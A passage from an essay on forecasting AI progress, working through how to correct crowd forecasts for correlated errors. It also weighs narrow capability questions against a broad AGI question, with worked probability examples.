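Suppose lasting biases are typically about 5 points, single questions miss by about 20, and the 50 benchmark forecasts were 10 points too low on average. If the questions' errors were independent, V, the variance of the average error due to chance, would be 8, and the analyst should add 7.6 points to future forecasts. If the errors had a correlation of r = 0.3, V would be about 126, and the analyst should add only 1.7. The 5-point figure is a guess, but the comparison shows how much the correction grows when an analyst counts one shared surprise as 50 independent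 ones.

The correction should also be larger if forecasters keep making the same mistake after seeing the results. Revenue forecasts are a better candidate for a larger correction than most, since they were too low in both 2025 and 2026, although the same cause may have driven rapid growth in both years. An analyst can test any correction by publishing it before the next questions open and scoring the forecasts with and without it. Metaculus recommends a similar advance commitment for comparing forecasters, because once the results are in, people can usually find a scoring method that favors the answer they want.

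### Several narrow questions instead of a broad one

Asking about programming, robotics, office work and scientific research instead of "When will AGI arrive?" leaves less room for different interpretations. Some of these questions will also resolve within a year or two, so forecasters get feedback and analysts can see which kinds of progress the crowd misjudges. A crowd that underestimates progress in programming and overestimates it in robotics might look unbiased on a single AGI question.

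Combining the answers is difficult, though. Suppose AGI requires five abilities and each has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance of having all five by then is 33% (0.8⁵) if they are independent, but 80% if one breakthrough would deliver them all. So forecasters also have to estimate how likely each ability is if the others arrive, which few people have practice doing.

Small biases also compound. If the crowd gives each of five abilities an 85% chance when 80% is correct, then, assuming independence, the forecast for all five together is 44% instead of 33%, so a 5-point error on each narrow question becomes an 11-point error on the broad one.

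The choice of questions can also introduce bias. Tasks that are easy to specify and score tend to be easier for AI too, so a set of narrow questions may make general ability look closer than it is. Question writers could include work that is harder to measure, such as managing a project for six months, and appoint judges to decide whether the AI succeeded, but that would bring back some of the ambiguity that narrow questions were meant to remove.
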